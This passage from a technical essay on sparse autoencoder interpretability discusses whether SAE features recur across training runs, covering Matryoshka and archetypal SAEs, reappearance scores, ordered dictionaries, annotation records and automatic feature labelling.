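The premise that no dictionary size is privileged is the hardest to settle. Dorrell shows that as an L1 dictionary grows, it keeps splitting its features until every ray in the data has its own. (A ray is the set of all activations that point in one direction, whatever their length.) On this account, there is no natural place to stop before the dictionary becomes little more than a list of the data. If atomic features exist, however, the right size is the number of them, which nobody knows. The largest dictionary Peng and colleagues tested may still be far too small.

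Practical tests haven't identified a best dictionary size either. When Leask and colleagues used single GPT-2 features to classify texts, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy differed between datasets. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one for the task. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise that no size is known to be privileged.

The conclusion about indices holds however these disputes end. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any equally efficient dictionary that describes the activations exactly must contain the same features, though possibly in a different order, so their indices could still change. If atomic features exist, moving labels would at least be a matching problem with a correct answer, as it usually is for functions. If they don't, some labels have no correct destination, however good the matching algorithm is.

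### Keeping general features with nested dictionaries

One reply is that splitting and absorption come from a poor training objective, which researchers can change. Bussmann and colleagues did so with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. Their main dictionary has 65,536 features, but its first 2,048 also have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as do its first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $M$ is the set of these five sizes, the loss is

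$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in M} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Suppose "female words" is among the first 2,048 features and "Lily" comes later. The smallest reconstruction can't use the later feature, so if the general feature stopped firing on "Lily", that reconstruction would lose the information and its error would rise. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature intact.

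The table compares this design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token.

| | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer and reconstruction was slightly worse, but a label such as "starts with S" is far more likely to be true of every word it should cover.

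The general features can still be inaccurate in another way. *Feature Hedging* (2025) points out that the innermost level is effectively a narrow SAE, which tends to mix correlated features together, an effect called hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general one's encoder, while hedging adds some of it. Weighting the nested losses unequally, so that the two effects partly cancel, improved results on several tests.

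Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same important features across training runs or sparsity levels, as Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their solution is to copy features from one dictionary to the next. After each run, they ranked the general features by estimated effect on the model's predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They placed these features' encoder rows at the start of the next dictionary, froze them and retrained everything else. They ran seven cycles, and 197 features were selected in both of the last two.

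This core was useful in new dictionaries, whereas the features in a random core of the same size almost stopped firing during training. The 197 features can keep their positions in every later dictionary, so a researcher could treat their indices as lasting identifiers. But they make up only 0.3% of a dictionary with 65,536 features, and they last because the researchers copied them. Their meaning also isn't completely fixed, because each new run learns new biases and decoder directions. A feature may therefore fire at a different threshold or add something different to the reconstruction.

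### Whether useful units have to be unique

Another reply is that dictionaries are not canonical but that this doesn't matter. A road map and a geological map divide the same country differently, and both are useful. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines an atomic unit as one that an explanation doesn't divide further at the level of detail the researcher has chosen. A dictionary with too few features for the chosen concepts has to omit or combine some of the concepts, while one with too many has unused features or several features for the same concept. On this view, a dictionary size can suit the researcher's purpose even if it isn't the one correct size for the model.

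This reply works for research that stays within one dictionary. OpenAI's team could find and steer a "toxic persona" feature without knowing whether another dictionary would contain it. But two teams can exchange labels by index only if they agree on a shared dictionary, and only for as long as that agreement lasts. They would also need to check the most important labels especially carefully, because Zhang and Wang found, across hundreds of SAEs, that the features accounting for the largest share of activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

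Code has no single correct level of division either. An analyst can comment on a basic block, name a function or describe a whole module. The lack of a single correct level therefore doesn't distinguish networks from code.

The levels in code are much more stable, though. An analyst can switch from functions to blocks and back and find the same functions, and naming a block doesn't remove it from its function. But when a researcher trains a larger dictionary, a general feature may disappear, or a new "Lily" feature may remove "Lily" from "female words". Inlining and disassembly errors can change the number of functions found in a build, but that number doesn't depend on how many the analyst asked for.

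A network's layers and neurons stay the same whichever dictionary a researcher trains, so the argument from non-canonical units doesn't apply to them. However, polysemantic neurons are hard to label.

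## What can be carried over when individual features do not recur

A researcher whose labelled feature has no match in a new dictionary can't tell from that alone whether the model has changed, because the feature may have been an accident of one training run. To tell these cases apart, Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each feature is to reappear when someone trains the dictionary again.

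### A reappearance score for each feature

They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's activations at layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, used 64 per token and saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting values. One SAE served as the anchor. The score of its feature $i$ is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a close match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big\}$$

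The term in the sum is 1 if SAE $k$ has a feature that close and 0 otherwise. The mean score was about 0.75, so a typical new dictionary would contain matches for roughly 12,300 of the anchor's features. Few features score near the mean, though. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it scores at least 0.95, which means it recurs in nearly every run, and unstable if it scores at most 0.05, which means it recurs in almost none. In one comparison with these settings, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

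The two groups of features differ in how often they fire and in how a language model explains them. The last two rows cover only explanations that predicted their feature's activity fairly well.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a feature fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

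A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar constructions. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, after seeing 100 explanations sorted into two unnamed groups, sorted another 100 with 88% accuracy.

To compare the groups' importance, the researchers set some features to zero and measured the damage. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. This ratio more than offsets the difference in frequency, since at the average rates four unstable features fire on a total of 0.72% of tokens and one stable feature fires on 0.44%. Removing the unstable features barely reduced the variance explained and raised the model's next-token loss only modestly, while removing the stable features did much more harm on both measures. The labels most at risk therefore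 tend to describe spelling patterns that matter little to the model's predictions, although some lost labels are specific and accurate, like the one for country names in court citations.

Scores from one setting don't apply to another. In Gemma-2-2B, between 0.5% and 4.2% of features were unstable, but 47% were unstable in the largest dictionary for one layer of Pythia-160M. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. At similar sparsity on GPT-2, an SAE with an L1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained less of the variance than TopK (83% versus 89%). Longer training made TopK features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

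### Different features in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can disagree about every feature in a region of activation space and still agree about the region. The simplest case is a plane. Feature values can't be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to cover a whole plane. Suppose that one run learns

$$\mathbf{a}_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{a}_2 = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big), \qquad \mathbf{a}_3 = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big)$$

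and another run learns the three directions halfway between them:

$$\mathbf{b}_1 = \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big), \qquad \mathbf{b}_2 = (-1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{b}_3 = \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big)$$

Both can describe the activation $(\tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ exactly:

$$2\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2 = 2\mathbf{b}_1 + \mathbf{b}_3 = \Big(\tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big)$$

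Each description uses two features, with values 2 and 1. If activations are spread evenly around the plane, training does not favor either set, and the starting values determine which one a run finds. Yet no direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the second, so none of the three features counts as recurring. A label on $\mathbf{a}_1$ cannot be correctly transferred to any feature in the second set, but a description of the whole plane would be equally true of both dictionaries.

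Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether real unstable features behave like this. They took the unstable features of one run and found the $r$-dimensional subspace that best captures their decoder directions. They then measured how much of another run's unstable directions lies in it:

$$\frac{\|P_r X'\|_F^2}{\|X'\|_F^2}$$

The columns of $X'$ are the other run's unstable directions, and $P_r$ projects them onto the first run's subspace. That subspace captured the other run's directions nearly as well as the first run's own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on another. It made many mistakes, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7. A researcher could still use such a classifier to estimate roughly which features in a new dictionary are unstable without training dozens more dictionaries.

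The subspace is large, however. Its effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the directions use, was 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A random direction would have $r/768$ of its squared length inside an $r$-dimensional subspace on average, so only overlap beyond that level is evidence of shared structure. The subspace also covers all the unstable features together, so it is far too broad to be given the label of any one of them. It would be useful for annotation only if it divided into smaller reproducible parts, each with its own meaning.

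Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that the mechanism in the plane example can produce unstable features. They created 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Since the plane contained 20 real features, a feature's failure to recur doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not cause every unstable feature in a real model.

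### Building a dictionary from recurring features

The reappearance score can also be used to choose which features are worth labelling. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, dropped any whose cosine similarity with one already in the pool was 0.7 or more, and scored the rest. They then initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 highest-scoring features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

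The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Starting from the lowest-scoring features was worse than starting from random values. On a standard set of tests, the new dictionary had better automatic explanations (0.850 against 0.818) and was slightly better at classifying texts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656). It did somewhat worse on two tests of whether removing features changes one concept without disturbing others (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

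The main drawback is having to train several dictionaries to produce one, although a modest number was enough to remove most unstable features. The brief training at the end also lowered some features' scores again, presumably because less reproducible directions help reconstruction. Labels written for the pooled dictionary should be easier to match later because most of its features also appear in ordinary runs.

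### Changing how dictionaries are trained

Other researchers have tried to make a single training run more reproducible. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, limit where decoder directions can go. They first group the activations into clusters with centres $\mathbf{c}_j$. Every decoder direction must then be a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{c}_j + \boldsymbol{\lambda}_i, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

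A limit on the length of $\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i$ keeps the direction close to real data. On the vision model DINOv2, matched features from different runs had an average cosine of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. The variance explained was almost the same (89.3% and 89.5%).

Because the decoders in these runs all started at the same cluster centres, Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the shared start from that of the constraint. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average matched cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement between two runs.

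| Training method | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, start at shared centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, start at shared centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary SAE that starts at the shared centres agrees across runs better than the archetypal one, and it also reconstructs better. The constraint therefore wasn't the source of the stability in these tests, and on Pythia it made reconstruction much worse. The tests were small, covering only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model. Fel and colleagues saw almost no loss of reconstruction in their much larger experiment, but that experiment can't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the shared starting point.

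Brzozowski and Chung call it stability when two runs agree at the end, and stabilisation when runs with different starts move towards each other. Shared cluster centres provide stability, which may be enough for someone who only wants labels to stay in place.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the encoder and decoder together by requiring $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i = 1$ for every feature, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's encoder row and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder vector. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to zero for many features, and those features also tend to be missing from other dictionaries. With the constraint, separately trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B agreed more closely throughout training. Dead features almost disappeared, and reconstruction improved. The evidence comes from two fairly small language models.

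The definition of an identifiable SAE in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* allows reproducible features to change order from one training run to the next. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) try to make the order consistent too. They extend the Matryoshka idea from a few nested sizes to every size, so the first feature must reconstruct the activations as well as possible on its own, then the first two together, and so on. Important features should then come first in every run.

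They prove that, under ideal conditions, this recovers the true features in order of frequency. The loss, however, rewards putting first whatever removes the most error, so a rare but strong feature could come before a common weak one. In practice they measure order with a rank correlation. If $\mu(j)$ is the position of feature $j$'s match in the other dictionary and $K$ is the number of features, it is

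$$1 - \frac{6\sum_{j}(j - \mu(j))^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

If the first two of four features swap places, this is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, although copying the labels by index would get half of them wrong. On Gemma-2-2B, ordered dictionaries with 4,096 features almost reached 0.8. At 0.8 across the whole dictionary, matches would typically be about 750 places apart. The order can narrow the search for a match, but the index is far from enough to identify it.

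The ordered dictionaries agreed more than Matryoshka SAEs on the early features but less on the later ones, and their average agreement was lower. They also took more compute to train and reconstructed slightly less accurately.

The newest of these methods drops the encoder. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, calculate the feature values $\mathbf{a}$ for each activation separately, by solving

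$$\min_{\mathbf{a} \geq 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x} - W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$$

Choi and colleagues then recalculate the nonzero values without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small, and discourage similar features from firing together. They argue that an encoder's quick estimates are often poor, and that training on poor estimates leads different runs to learn different dictionaries. Across four small vision and language models, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their values had a correlation of 0.78. These results are 1.9% and 13.3% better, respectively, than the best existing method on each measure. Training is slower, and they haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

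Choi and colleagues' method may also make it harder to move labels to a larger dictionary. In one example, a "Golden Retriever" feature corresponded to six features in a dictionary four times the size, for things like fur, tails and puppies. The ReLU and TopK dictionaries kept an almost identical retriever feature at both sizes. Choi and colleagues see the finer features as an advantage, and they may be one for discovering concepts, but the old label doesn't exactly fit any of them.

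### What an annotation record could contain

None of these methods makes it safe to carry over a feature's index alone. A record could instead store enough evidence about each feature to retest its label. No published system seems to store everything in the table below, so the design is inferred from the experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Stored item | What it would let a researcher test | Main limitation |
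|---|---|---|
| Dictionary version (model, layer and a hash of the file) | Whether the old index still applies | No help once someone replaces the dictionary |
| Decoder direction, encoder row and threshold | Which new feature is closest, and whether steering with the old direction still works | Needs the same activation space or a learned map into the new one |
| Passages on which the feature fires, and similar ones on which it doesn't | Which new feature, or group of features, separates the two sets | Covers only the behaviour in the stored passages |
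| Measured effects on fixed inputs | Whether ablating a candidate changes the output in the same way | A changed model may use the same feature differently |
| Reappearance score, number of runs and cosine threshold | How surprising a missing match is | Holds for one model, layer and training method |

Apart from the dictionary version, these items can't give an exact match the way content-derived identifiers do for functions whose code is unchanged. Two training runs never produce exactly the same numbers, so every comparison needs a threshold.

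The passages are the most portable item because a model of any architecture can process them. For example, the feature for country names in court citations had no good match in a second dictionary. A researcher could use the stored citations to check whether several features in the second dictionary together identify them. If no combination does, the researcher could train a linear probe on the passages and attach the label to the probe. The passages that don't activate the original feature also matter, because without them a feature for legal text in general would look like a good match.

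A stored direction isn't enough to identify a feature. When Li shuffled the encoder rows in copies of dictionaries, every feature kept a match with an identical direction, but no pair passed the ablation test. The record should therefore also include the encoder row and the threshold. In a dictionary without an encoder, such as that of Choi and colleagues, a feature's value depends on all the other features, so the record would have to point to the whole dictionary.

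The reappearance score helps to interpret a missing match after the model itself has changed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that fine-tuning removed a concept, and the new dictionary has no matching feature. If the feature normally reappears in 98% of runs, the probability that it has really gone rises to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 0.85$$

If a feature normally reappears in only 5% of runs, the same calculation gives about 0.10, so the missing match is almost no evidence. The number of runs also matters. A feature that reappears in 80% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in every one of five runs, so finding a feature in all five doesn't show that it is stable.

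### Generating new labels

It may be easier to label the new dictionary from scratch. The usual method requires running the model over a large text collection to find the passages that activate each feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, avoid this by training a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone. They give the model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation and, at one layer, add the direction to its activations $\mathbf{h}$ on some of the prompt's tokens:

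$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations on those tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the relative strength of the addition. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned only the later layers, using up to 48,000 features with explanations from Neuronpedia.

For features left out of training, the best version (based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3) agreed with Neuronpedia's explanation 52–81% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the test features. Without fine-tuning, agreement was at most 2.5%. On another dictionary for the same layer, also left out of training, agreement was 57–66%. For a smaller Gemma model, Meng and colleagues learned a linear map between the two activation spaces, and agreement was 32–49%.

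These percentages measure agreement between two automatic explanations, as judged by a language model, so either explanation could be wrong. In one disagreement, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new one was "forever", the token that activated the feature most strongly. Meng and colleagues kept only features with good Neuronpedia explanations for these tests, so agreement on a whole dictionary would probably be lower.

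Generating new labels requires no matching and covers every feature, including those the old dictionary lacked. But an old label may include a person's corrections or the results of steering experiments, as with OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, and relabelling discards that work. A sensible compromise would be to generate a new label for every feature and also carry over the old one when the match passes the tests. If the two labels differ, the researcher can check which better predicts when the new feature fires.

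### Similar labels on different features

Pairing features by their automatic labels cannot replace the matching tests, because many features can share a label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that a human expert had labelled in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

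Many of the features that share a label come from different layers or models, where nobody would confuse them. But features within one layer can also share a label. Ten features at a single location in one model were all labeled "she". The expert's notes include details that the short labels leave out, such as that some "plural nouns" features fire mainly in algebra or scientific writing.

Labels generated from directions have the same weakness. In one Gemma dictionary, SAEVerbalizer labeled two features "lessons learned" and "lessons", although their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.09. The method also gives two features with the same direction the same label, even if they fire on different inputs, because it uses only the direction.

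High explanation scores don't solve this, because they show that a label predicts when one feature fires, and the same label may predict another feature just as well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, which has learned nothing about language, could also get high explanation scores, even though few of their features recurred between runs.

McCann proposes a stricter test, but hasn't yet tried it. It uses passages on which only one of two similar features fires. A judge has to say which feature fired on each passage, using only one feature's label. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge can only guess and will be right about half the time. Passages of this kind could also help to check a match between an old feature and a new one. If the two features almost always fire together, there will be few such passages. If there are many,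 the researcher can read them to see what the shared label has missed.
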